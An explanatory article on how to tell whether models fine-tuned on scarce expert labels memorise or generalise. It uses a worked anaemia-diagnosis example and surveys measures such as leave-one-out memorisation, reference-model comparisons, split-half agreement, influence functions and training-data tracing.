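# Memorisation and generalisation in models trained on scarce expert feedback

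## What is the difference between reproducing examples and working out new answers?

A machine-learning model has memorised a case if it gets the case right after training on it, but would have got it wrong if trained only on the other cases. It generalises if it gets cases right that were not in its training data. The difference matters most where examples are few. In medicine, law and much of science, often only a trained specialist can supply the right answer, so a developer may have only a few hundred or a few thousand answers to train on. A modern model can easily store a few hundred answers, so a perfect score on them is poor evidence that it will get new cases right.

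### Training, labels and tests

Suppose a hospital wants a model to name the cause of a patient's anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells. A haematologist, a specialist in blood diseases, reads the records of 200 anaemic patients and writes a diagnosis on each. These 200 records are the training data. A label is the answer, score or preference that a person attaches to a case, which here is the haematologist's diagnosis. The model is a mathematical function that takes blood results as inputs and gives diagnoses as outputs. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

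The hospital needs the model to work for future patients, but nobody can measure its error on all of them. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) explain in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation, that developers can only estimate this error from a finite test set, which has to be separate from the training data and representative of future cases. A test on cases kept out of training is called a held-out test. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, define the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error on the training cases and its error on the test cases.

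The hospital would probably start from a model that had already been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses general text or images and no expert feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this stage at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate given answers, such as the 200 diagnoses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training rewards the good ones.

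Reinforcement learning requires many thousands of judgements about which answers are good and which are bad. A program can often check answers in mathematics and computer code, but a person has to judge a diagnosis or a legal opinion, and no specialist has time to judge every attempt. Developers therefore often train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score answers in a person's place. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives saving human feedback as the reason for doing this. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes. If the reward model scores one answer a and another b, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores so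 that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.

### What experts supply

Expert feedback is feedback that only a trained specialist can give. Its forms include labels, demonstrations and preferences. A haematologist's one-line diagnosis is a label. A demonstration is a complete answer for the model to imitate, such as a written report that goes from the blood results to the diagnosis and the next test to order. A preference is a choice between two draft reports. It is quick to give but provides little information, because the choice alone doesn't show which sentence decided it.

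Experts can put their reasons in writing as scoring criteria, or a rubric, by listing what a good answer must contain and giving each item a weight. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) compute the score as the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. If naming the deficiency is worth 5 points, looking for hidden bleeding 3 and proposing a follow-up date 2, a report that omits only the bleeding scores 70%. Criteria can also be reused after the expert has written them. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) asked experts to grade roughly 100 examples and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into criteria that a language model could apply throughout training.

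### Why there is so little of it

Specialist feedback is expensive, and it is slow to collect because the judgements are hard. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train AI, and $170 for experts in condensed matter physics, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Shah and colleagues needed 919 hours from 20 clinicians over five months to obtain 3,108 usable sets of scoring criteria, or 17.7 minutes and about $29.50 for each. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical test, budgeted an hour of physicians' time per case, with half an hour to create it and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. Outlining a complex tumour, such as a pancreatic cancer, on a scan can take more than an hour, according to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*.

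At those rates the hospital's 200 cases would take between 59 and 200 hours of specialist time. The bill would be manageable, and the richest AI developers buy far more expert work than that. Mercor, a start-up that sells them training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). But a hospital's few qualified specialists have patients to see, and extra money does not quickly produce more specialists. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in practice, experts' availability limits labelling more than cost does. Two ophthalmologists at a Seoul hospital had time to take their project from 81 labelled eye images to 481.

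Experts also disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined a large collection of physicians' verdicts on AI-written medical answers. The physicians split in 22.5% of cases, mostly where the answer was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The paper also cites work on breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% agreement overall and 48% on borderline abnormalities. A careful developer therefore pays for several opinions on the same case. *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical language models, brought in a third senior physician whenever the others disagreed about which answer was better.

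Disagreement between experts also makes it less clear what a model should learn. In screening for cervical cancer, experienced readers agree only moderately on borderline samples, and the review *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* warns that a model trained on one pathologist's labels may learn that pathologist's tendencies. Such a model could match every label it was trained on and still be wrong by another pathologist's standards.

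### Four ways to score 200 out of 200

Suppose each of the hospital's records holds three measurements: the average volume of the red cells (in femtolitres), the level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron (in micrograms per litre), and the level of vitamin B12 (in nanograms per litre). The patients fall into three groups, with the boundaries simplified here:

- 120 lack iron. They all have small cells, under 80, and ferritin under 15. Their B12 lies between 200 and 500.
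- 50 lack vitamin B12. They all have large cells, over 100, and B12 under 200, with normal ferritin.
- 30 are anaemic for some other reason, and all three of their measurements are normal.

Nobody among the 200 lacks both iron and B12.

Here are four systems the hospital could build from these records. A lookup table stores every record and returns the diagnosis when a patient's three numbers match a stored record exactly. A nearest-match rule stores the same records but returns the diagnosis of the closest one, measuring distance as the square root of the summed squared differences. A cell-size rule discards the records and keeps two cut-offs. A cell size below 80 means iron deficiency, one above 100 means B12 deficiency, and anything between means another cause. The last system combines two rules, that ferritin below 15 means iron deficiency and that B12 below 200 means B12 deficiency.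 It reports every deficiency it finds, or "other cause" if it finds none.

All four get all 200 training cases right. The lookup table does so by construction, as long as no two patients share the same numbers but differ in diagnosis. The nearest-match rule does so because each training case is its own closest record. The cell-size rule and the combined rules do so because they fit the pattern in the three groups. The four give different answers for new patients, whose cell volume, ferritin and B12 appear in that order in the table.

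| System | 200 training cases | Ordinary iron deficiency (73, 9, 350) | Iron deficiency with high B12 (76, 12, 610) | Both deficiencies (90, 8, 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 200 right | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Nearest match | 200 right | Right | Wrong: "other cause" | Half right: B12 only |
| Cell-size rule | 200 right | Right | Right | Wrong: "other cause" |
| Two rules combined | 200 right | Right | Right | Right |

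The patient with ordinary iron deficiency nearly matches a stored record with the values 72, 8 and 350. That is close enough for the nearest-match rule, but the lookup table needs an exact match. The nearest-match rule fails on the patient with high B12 because B12 values run into the hundreds and outweigh the other measurements. The closest stored record, at a distance of 79, belongs to someone with values of 88, 90 and 605 and a different illness, while every iron-deficient patient in the training data is at least 110 away. Rescaling the measurements might fix this, but somebody would have to know how much each one should count, which is a large part of what the model was supposed to learn.

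The patient who lacks both iron and B12 is harder to diagnose. Iron deficiency makes red cells small and B12 deficiency makes them large, so the average size can be normal, and the cell-size rule then misses both deficiencies. The nearest-match rule can only copy a diagnosis the haematologist has already written, and this isn't one of them. The combined rules get it right because the ferritin rule and the B12 rule, which fit different groups of patients, can both apply to the same person. This is synthesis, a form of generalisation that combines separately learned pieces to answer a case no single training example covers. An ordinary test might never reveal it, because the cell-size rule and the combined rules would score the same on fifty more patients from the three familiar groups.

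### Three sources of a right answer

The four toy systems had only the 200 records to learn from. A pretrained model has also learned from its pretraining text, which makes its correct diagnoses harder to interpret. A correct answer may be a stored label, because that patient or a near copy was among the 200, or it may come from a rule that the model learned from the labels, or from an ability that it already had. If the pretraining text included haematology textbooks, the model was trained on the ferritin and B12 cut-offs many times, and probably on mixed deficiencies as well. The 200 labels may then have done little more than establish what kind of answer the hospital wants. Researchers say in such cases that the labels elicited the ability.

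If a model trained from scratch on the 200 records correctly diagnoses the patient with both deficiencies, that is good evidence of synthesis, since the records contain no such patient. But a pretrained model that gives the same diagnosis could equally be reproducing a textbook page from its training data.

The hospital has a practical reason to care whether the model's answers come from stored labels, a rule learned from those labels, or pretraining. If the model relies on stored labels, each new kind of patient will need its own label. If it has learned a rule, the rule will work for new patients as long as they fit it. If the answers come from pretraining, another 200 labels may improve the model very little, and it will be weakest on topics the textbooks don't cover, such as a disease that doctors first described last month.

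A single answer can also draw on both pretraining and the hospital's labels. Suppose this hospital diagnosed iron deficiency at any ferritin below 30, while the textbooks put the limit at 15. For a patient with a ferritin of 22, a model that relied on pretraining alone would report another cause, and one that had learned from the hospital's labels would report iron deficiency. Even the second model might have learned from pretraining that ferritin matters, and from the labels only that the limit moves from 15 to 30.

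### A matter of degree

Models therefore cannot be sorted into those that memorise and those that generalise. Usynin and colleagues call the distinction somewhat artificial, because nobody can say exactly where general patterns end and stored examples begin. Their clearest example is nearest-match methods, which learn by storing examples and work by looking them up, yet can still answer new cases, as one did for the patient with ordinary iron deficiency.

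A model can both generalise and memorise. Infection raises ferritin, so a patient can lack iron and still have a ferritin of 60. Suppose one of the 200 was such a patient, and the haematologist, who knew about the infection, still wrote "iron deficiency". A model could learn the ferritin rule from the other 199 and store this patient as an exception. It would have generalised from most of its data and memorised one record. Its dependence on that record could also be partial. Because training involves chance, models trained with the record might diagnose this patient correctly every time, while models trained without it might do so four times in ten. The formal measure of memorisation is the difference between those two rates. The stored exception might also help the model correctly diagnose a new infected patient with similar blood results.

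## How can one tell whether an answer depends on a training example?

The most direct way to find out is to train the model again without the example and see whether the answer changes. This is practical for a few hundred expert labels but usually not for pretraining text, so researchers also use indirect methods. They compare the model with a reference model, train two models on separate halves of the data, or trace an answer back to particular training documents.

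### Leaving the example out

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the idea of leaving an example out into a formal definition. For a training example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on all the data gives yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on all the data except i gives yᵢ for xᵢ]

Training involves chance, for example in the random starting values of the parameters, so a researcher has to estimate each probability from several training runs. For the hospital's infected patient, with rates of 100% and 40%, the score is 0.6. Feldman counts a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Researchers later used the term "counterfactual memorisation" for the same difference averaged over many models and many random selections of training data.

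The subtraction also works for cases outside the training data. Suppose models diagnose a new infected patient correctly 80% of the time if the stored record was in their training data, and 50% of the time if it wasn't. The record's influence on the new diagnosis is then 0.3. Feldman and Zhang (2020) define influence this way in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* and treat memorisation as an example's influence on itself.

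Feldman also shows that, on average over possible training sets, the mean memorisation score equals the generalisation gap. If the hospital's model gets 100% of its training cases right and 85% of new ones, the mean score is about 0.15. That could mean 30 fully memorised labels out of 200, or a much larger number of partly memorised ones. A held-out test therefore lets the hospital estimate the total amount of memorisation, but it can find out which records the model memorised only by retraining.

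Retraining is the best way to measure memorisation, but it takes a lot of computing for large datasets. The number of runs needed per example grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, and Feldman and Zhang calculate that 50,000 images would take millions of runs to get the standard deviation below 0.1. Retraining is more practical when labels are scarce. The hospital has only 200 records, so leaving each one out 25 times takes 5,000 runs and keeps the standard error of each left-out accuracy at or below 0.1. If one fine-tuning run takes two minutes on a single processor, the 5,000 runs take about a week. A rough version with one run per record takes less than seven hours.

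For larger datasets, Feldman and Zhang found a way to use every training run for every example:

1. Draw many random subsets of the data, each containing, say, 70% of the examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each example, divide the models into those that trained on it and those that did not.
4. Subtract the accuracy of the models without the example from the accuracy of the models with it.

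They prove that the expected squared error is at most 1/(pt) + 1/((1−p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2, where t is the number of models and p is the share of examples included or the share left out, whichever is smaller. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with p = 0.3. By this bound, the typical error of each score is at most about 0.05.

With few models, the scores are much less certain. Suppose the hospital trains 25 models, 20 with a certain patient's record and 5 without it. If 19 of the 20 models trained with the record diagnose the patient correctly (0.95), and 2 of the 5 trained without it do (0.40), the memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, just over Feldman's example threshold. If one more of the five models were right, the score would be 0.35. The standard error is about 0.22, and nearly all of it comes from the five models trained without the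 record. Training each model on a random half of the data, so that 12 or 13 models leave out any given record, would reduce the standard error to about 0.15 with the same amount of computing.

In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) trained 40 translation models for each of five language pairs, each model on a random half of a dataset of one million sentence pairs. They recorded the probability each model assigned to the reference translation, which yields more information per run than counting right answers. To check reliability, they calculated the scores separately from the first 20 models and the other 20, and the two sets correlated at 0.94.

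Their examples also show why it helps to report both numbers in the subtraction. One English sentence read "Then we had our little adventure up in Alaska and things started to change", and its Dutch translation left out the adventure. Models trained on the pair gave the translation an average probability of 0.80 per token (a word or part of a word), and models trained without it gave 0.22. The score was 0.58, which makes sense, since nobody could guess the omission from the English. But badly mismatched translations often got low scores, because the models failed to learn them even after 100 passes through the data. A score near zero can mean either that the model would have got the example right without training on it, or that it gets the example wrong even after training on it.

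Near copies can hide memorisation. If two of the hospital's 200 patients have the same rare disease and similar blood results, a model that trains without one of them can still copy the diagnosis from the other. Both records then score close to zero under Feldman's definition, even though the model has memorised the diagnosis. Leaving out both records together solves this, which in practice means leaving out all records of the same patient or the same rare disease. Random subsets sometimes leave out both records, which is one reason their scores differ somewhat from those of strict leave-one-out. Another reason is that each model trains on less data.

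Feldman and Zhang also tried a substitute that needed less computation. They trained a network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This failed completely to detect memorised examples, and they concluded that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers. A hospital that wants to leave a record out has to do so from the start of fine-tuning.

### Comparing with a reference model

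Leaving out labels cannot show how much an answer depends on pretraining. A hospital can't remove a haematology textbook from the training data of a model it has downloaded, and few developers would repeat pretraining to find out what one book contributed. A reference model gives an estimate without retraining by showing how predictable the answer was for a model that did not learn it from the example being tested.

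Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make this comparison in bits. In the most efficient code, an answer with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to write down. An answer with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and an answer with a probability of one in a million takes about 20. The number of bits memorised is the saving that the trained model makes possible:

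bits memorised = −log₂ p(reference) + log₂ max[p(trained), p(reference)]

Suppose a sentence from a patient's record takes 20 bits to encode under the reference model and 2 bits under the trained model, which assigns it a probability of one quarter. The trained model has memorised 18 bits of the sentence. If the reference model predicts the sentence better than the trained model does, the measured memorisation is zero.

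The subtraction is meant to remove whatever a competent model could have produced without the example. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A trained model could reproduce this number by calculating it. Writing down 31 random digits takes about 103 bits, but a reference model that can do arithmetic also gives this number a high probability, so few bits remain to count as memorised.

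Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small language models on random sequences, which contain nothing general to learn. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The paper won an honourable mention at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers called the estimate a bold claim (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*).

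If the estimate is even roughly right, a few hundred labels take up very little of a model's capacity. A label that picks one of three diagnoses carries at most 1.6 bits, so the hospital's 200 labels contain at most about 317 bits, which 88 parameters could store. A model with a billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits. The estimate comes from models trained from scratch, and a pretrained model has already used much of its capacity, but the margin is so large that this hardly matters. The model therefore has enough room to memorise a few hundred labels without learning the rule behind them.

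The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. Using the pretrained model from before fine-tuning as the reference gives misleading results. The table uses invented numbers to compare two patients. One has a ferritin level between the textbook limit of 15 and the hospital's limit of 30, and the other is the infected patient, whose label is an exception to both limits. The last two columns give the bits that count as memorised under each reference.

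| Patient labelled "iron deficiency" | Bits under the pretrained model | Bits under a model trained on other patients' labels | Bits under the model trained on this label | Memorised, pretrained reference | Memorised, other-patients reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferritin 22, no infection | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Ferritin 60, with infection | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Both labels appear to be memorised when the pretrained model is the reference. But the model being tested has learned the hospital's limit from many patients, and it would have diagnosed the patient with a ferritin of 22 correctly without that patient's label. A reference trained on the hospital's other patients has also learned the limit, so only the exception appears to be memorised when that reference is used.

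In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) base their measure on a reference of this kind. They divide the data at random into halves, train one model on each, and use each model as the reference for the other. An example's score is log p(trained) − log p(reference), averaged over the tokens of the answer. They prove that, averaged over random divisions and training runs, this score equals counterfactual memorisation for models trained on half of the data. Two training runs therefore give an unbiased but noisy estimate for every example. Judging single records requires repeating the division several times, as in Feldman and Zhang's subsampling.

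To see when models memorise, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues invented files on job applicants. The model had to give each applicant's portal number, which an unstated rule determined from six details in the file. The rule came in five levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the models learned the rule after a few passes through the data, and they memorised almost nothing if training stopped when the error on held-out cases was lowest. At the harder levels, they never learned the rule and instead associated each number with the applicant's name and identifier. The files were the same at every level, so the difference came from how hard the rule was to learn.

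A second experiment is close to the hospital's situation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took published clinical cases, attached an invented identifier such as ZYRA-4927 to each, and trained models to give the diagnosis. They then asked the models for the diagnosis given only the identifier. A model that consistently answers correctly must have stored which patient had which disease. In this experiment and two others, on job applicants and student essays, models memorised each example more strongly when there were fewer training examples. Stopping training when held-out error was lowest prevented much but not all of the memorisation.

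Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, do without a second model. They compare the probability of a continuation s after its original opening p with its average probability after other openings, sampled from the training data. A passage counts as memorised if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

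Here P(s) is the average over the other openings, and the user chooses the thresholds m and n. If the opening is "The murder was committed by" and the continuation is "John Doe", the first probability may be high because John Doe is a common placeholder name. In that case, the model also produces the name after many other openings, so the ratio stays low.

Calculating the ratio only requires running the model. To check it, Tiwari and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia passages, retrained a small language model without each one in turn, and compared the ratio with counterfactual memorisation. The correlation was 0.71. They then applied the ratio to the largest Llama and OPT models they tested. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that would count as memorised under the usual test, verbatim reproduction, did not count as memorised under the ratio.

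The metric suits long passages of text better than short expert labels. If 60% of the hospital's patients lack iron, the average probability of "iron deficiency" is about 0.6, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Any threshold above that would miss the infected patient, whose label the model did memorise. For a disease that affects one patient in 200, the ratio can approach 200 without any memorisation, because a model that has learned to recognise the disease names it only for patients who have it. The ratio can also be high without memorisation for the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which is a likely continuation of that question and of almost no other text. A high ratio shows that an answer is specific to its question, as are most correct answers to hard questions.

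### Training on separate halves

Training two models on separate halves of the data can also show whether their answers to new cases depend on particular examples. If the models agree on a new case, the answer does not depend on which half they trained on. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) with diffusion models, which generate an image from random noise by removing the noise step by step. They trained pairs of models on photographs of faces, with no photograph shared between the two training sets, and started both models from the same noise.

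When trained on 1 to 100 photographs each, the two models produced near copies of their own training images, so their outputs showed different people. With 1,000 photographs each, the outputs still resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the models generated almost the same face, and it no longer resembled any photograph in either training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues consider this stronger evidence of generalisation than similar average scores on training and test images, because it comes from comparing individual outputs.

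The hospital could train one model on 100 of its records and a second on the other 100, then run both on a thousand patients whom no haematologist has diagnosed. This takes two training runs and no new labels. Disagreements would point to patients whose diagnosis depends on which records the model was trained on. However, the models would agree on some patients by chance. Two models that guessed at random, each giving the three diagnoses in the proportions 60%, 25% and 15%, would agree on 44.5% of patients. The result also applies only to models trained on 100 labels, and a model trained on all 200 may do better.

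Agreement between models is not evidence of accuracy, though. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as low variance, meaning that the result hardly changes with the training sample, and they say this leaves out any error the models share. For example, both halves of the hospital's data support the cell-size rule, so two models could learn it, agree on every patient and miss everyone who lacks both iron and B12. Pretraining makes the test even harder to interpret. Two copies of the same pretrained model may agree after fine-tuning because they agreed before it, so the hospital should also measure how often they agree with the original pretrained model.

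Simple shared statistics can produce much of the agreement too. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on two separate sets of 30,000 small face images. They also generated images from the same noise with a linear formula that used only each set's average image and the way its pixels vary together. The formula produced nearly identical images for the two sets, and these looked similar to the models' images. When they divided the images so that these statistics differed between the sets, the models agreed much less.

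Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, worked out exactly what agreement can miss in a simplified setting. Each of n examples consists of d measurements, and one hidden factor of strength β makes the measurements vary together. In medical records this could be an illness that shifts many blood values at once. The model learns only how the measurements vary together, and uses this to generate new examples. As n grows, three things happen:

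- Copying of training examples fades while n is still far smaller than d.
- Agreement between separately trained models rises gradually as n becomes comparable to d.
- The models begin to recover the hidden factor abruptly, when n/d passes 1/β².

Models begin to recover a weak factor with β = 0.5 at n = 4d. Just below that point, by their formula, two models' agreement is above 0.9 out of 1, yet the models' estimates of the hidden factor are unrelated. Two models can thus give nearly the same output before either has learned the main factor behind the data. Maillard and Goldt found a similar separation in diffusion models trained on real faces, including in images from the experiment of Kadkhodaie and colleagues. They also point out that two models may agree because both leave out the same part of the data, such as a disease that appears in neither half of the records. Whether the analysis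 extends to models that generate text is an open question.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out an example without any retraining. They rest on the idea that removing one example from a large training set changes the parameters only slightly, so calculus can approximate the change. Let g(z) be the gradient of the error on training example z, which is a list showing how fast that error changes as each parameter changes. Let g(t) be the same for test case t, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. If the training set has n examples, then:

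change in error on t when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A large positive value means the model would do worse on t without z. The approximation is very accurate in a simple model. If the only parameter is the average of 200 measurements and the error is half the squared difference, removing one measurement moves the average by 1/199 of that measurement's distance from it, and the formula predicts 1/200.

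The formula is less reliable for large neural networks. It assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the error, which it often hasn't. For a model with a billion parameters, the matrix H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of influence functions in fine-tuning, cites several recent findings that, in large language models, the estimates correspond only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting examples. Checking the estimates requires the retraining that they were supposed to avoid. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models generalise grammar, validation by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. A hospital with 200 labels would do better to skip the estimates and test by retraining.

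Influence functions are more useful for pretraining data, where retraining is rarely feasible. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses them to argue that models reason by drawing on procedural knowledge, meaning text that shows how to carry out a type of task. If this is right, a model's diagnosis of the patient with both deficiencies might depend more on pages that explain how to read ferritin and B12 results than on any page about such a patient. Like every answer, the diagnosis would still depend on training data, but the model would have to apply the procedure to new numbers. The argument relies on estimated influence, so it is subject to the same doubts about how well the estimates match the effects of actually removing examples.

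Another approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens, for models whose training data are available to search. It finds the longest stretches of an output that occur word for word in the training data, then retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks them by relevance. A sorted index of the text keeps this fast, because the search time grows only with the logarithm of the amount of text.

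The search depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. The search would miss a medical model's paraphrase of a textbook for the same reason.

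The location of a match within an answer also matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a language model's answers to moral questions and found little copying overall. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Decisions are short, so a small share is expected. A match in a decision would also mean little, because words such as "iron deficiency" appear in many documents, and finding them there does not show why the model gave that answer for a particular patient.

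### Why reproducing a text does not prove memorisation

Many studies give a model the beginning of a training document and see whether it continues word for word. The test is popular because it is easy to run. As *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, it requires only the model and the text, whereas counterfactual memorisation also requires the training data and further training runs. But a model can complete a text correctly because the text is predictable.

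*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) filtered passages out of the training data and tested whether the model still completed them. The passages it still completed included the letters of the alphabet, a run of December dates with their weekdays, and a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. A model can continue the dates by counting, and it can learn the presidents from other documents that present them differently. Predictable text is common in tests of this kind. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found many training documents that a small language model could continue for 25 tokens, notably software licences and other boilerplate.

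Morris and colleagues measured how much of the reproduction happens because the text is predictable. They removed duplicates from their data, gave models the first half of 64-token passages, and counted how often the models completed the rest exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. As the training set grew, the rate fell and levelled off above zero. By then it was almost exactly the same as the rate for passages the models had never trained on, so the successful completions were not evidence of memorisation.

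*FictionalQA* (2025) provides invented documents that nobody could predict, so a model that completes one word for word must have trained on it. Before training on these documents, models completed almost none of them, and the rate for invented documents kept out of training stayed near zero throughout. The clinical identifiers of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues work on the same principle. A hospital could add such identifiers to its own records before fine-tuning, though the model would then have one more thing to store.

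A model that fails to reproduce a text may still have memorised part of it. Models tend to make smaller errors on text they trained on, so Morris and colleagues also tried to infer from a model's error on a passage whether the passage had been in its training data. In some cases this method scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, even though the model could not complete any of its training passages.

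## Does memorising examples help or hurt on new cases?

Memorising examples can help or hurt on new cases. A memorised label helps if it is correct, no rule would have predicted it, and similar cases appear later. Memorising hurts when it lets a model fit its training data without learning a rule that the data contain.

### Why the best model may have to memorise

The models that do best on standard image and text benchmarks typically get 95% to 100% of their training cases right, but often only 50% to 80% of the test cases. Machine-learning courses usually teach that memorisation is the opposite of generalisation, and that developers should limit a model's complexity until it stops storing oddities and mislabelled examples, because these will not recur. Feldman set out to explain why models that memorise so much do so well.

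One label covers many kinds of case, which Feldman calls subpopulations. The label "bird", for example, covers hundreds of species, some photographed close up and others in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, many are rare, and nobody knows in advance how common each one is. A model may be unable to classify a subpopulation correctly until it has trained on at least one example of it.

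In a training set drawn from such data, some subpopulations appear exactly once. The benefit of memorising one of these singletons depends on how common its subpopulation is. With n training examples, a subpopulation that makes up 1/n of all cases will appear about once, and storing its label raises accuracy on new cases by about 1/n. A subpopulation a hundred times rarer can also appear once by chance, but storing its label gains almost nothing. The training data do not distinguish these two kinds of singleton, so a model can benefit from the useful ones only by memorising the nearly useless ones as well.

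Suppose anaemia has ten rare causes that each affect 1 patient in 200, and a hundred very rare causes that each affect 1 in 20,000. The hospital should expect its 200 records to include about 3.7 singletons with a rare cause and 1.0 with a very rare one. A model that memorises none of these singletons, and so misdiagnoses every future patient with the same diseases, loses about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. Nearly all of that loss comes from the rare causes, but the hospital can't tell from its records which singletons have a rare cause and which have a very rare one.

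Feldman's theorem puts a lower bound on this loss:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). The formula weights each frequency by this probability, so τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. For the hospital's rare diseases, τ is 0.79/200, or about 0.4%.

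The proof assumes that a subpopulation's frequency is independent of its label. A singleton's label therefore gives no information about how common its subpopulation is, so each singleton the model gets wrong adds τ to the expected error, however well the model does elsewhere. Subpopulations that appear twice or more add similar terms. A model achieves the lowest possible error by fitting every training label and making the best available prediction for subpopulations absent from the training data, which doesn't require knowing the frequencies.

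Feldman shows how large the effect can be using a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are singletons, and each one a model fails to fit lowers its expected accuracy by at least 0.47/n. If every singleton came from the rarest item, the reduction would be only 0.09/n. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a model that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 points higher. The 7 points are roughly 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, where 0.9 is the chance that a guess among ten classes is wrong.

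The argument for memorising depends on several assumptions:

- **The other examples do not reveal the label.** The true pattern may be too complex, or finding it may take too much computation. If a learnable rule gives the label, a model can get the singleton right without memorising it.
- **Labels are mostly right.** When some are wrong, Feldman multiplies the cost of not fitting a singleton by the margin by which its label is the most likely one. If a diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right and the likeliest alternative has 15%, the margin is 0.65. In a common subpopulation, the other labels expose a mistake, and memorising it can do harm.
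- **A stored label carries over to similar cases.** Feldman argues that this is likely for nearest-match methods and for neural networks.
- **New cases come from the same mix as the training cases.** A change in that mix can turn a harmless habit into a serious error.

Privacy research offers some indirect evidence that memorisation helps on new cases. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any single example can change the model, which prevents it from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers in which a model reached 92.8% accuracy with ordinary training and 82.7% with differential privacy. But the method also adds noise to training, which may account for part of the ten-point drop.

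### The test on images

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory more directly, using memorisation and influence scores they estimated from thousands of training runs. On ImageNet, 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. The gap is modest, as one would expect if the memorised examples include many outliers and mislabelled pictures.

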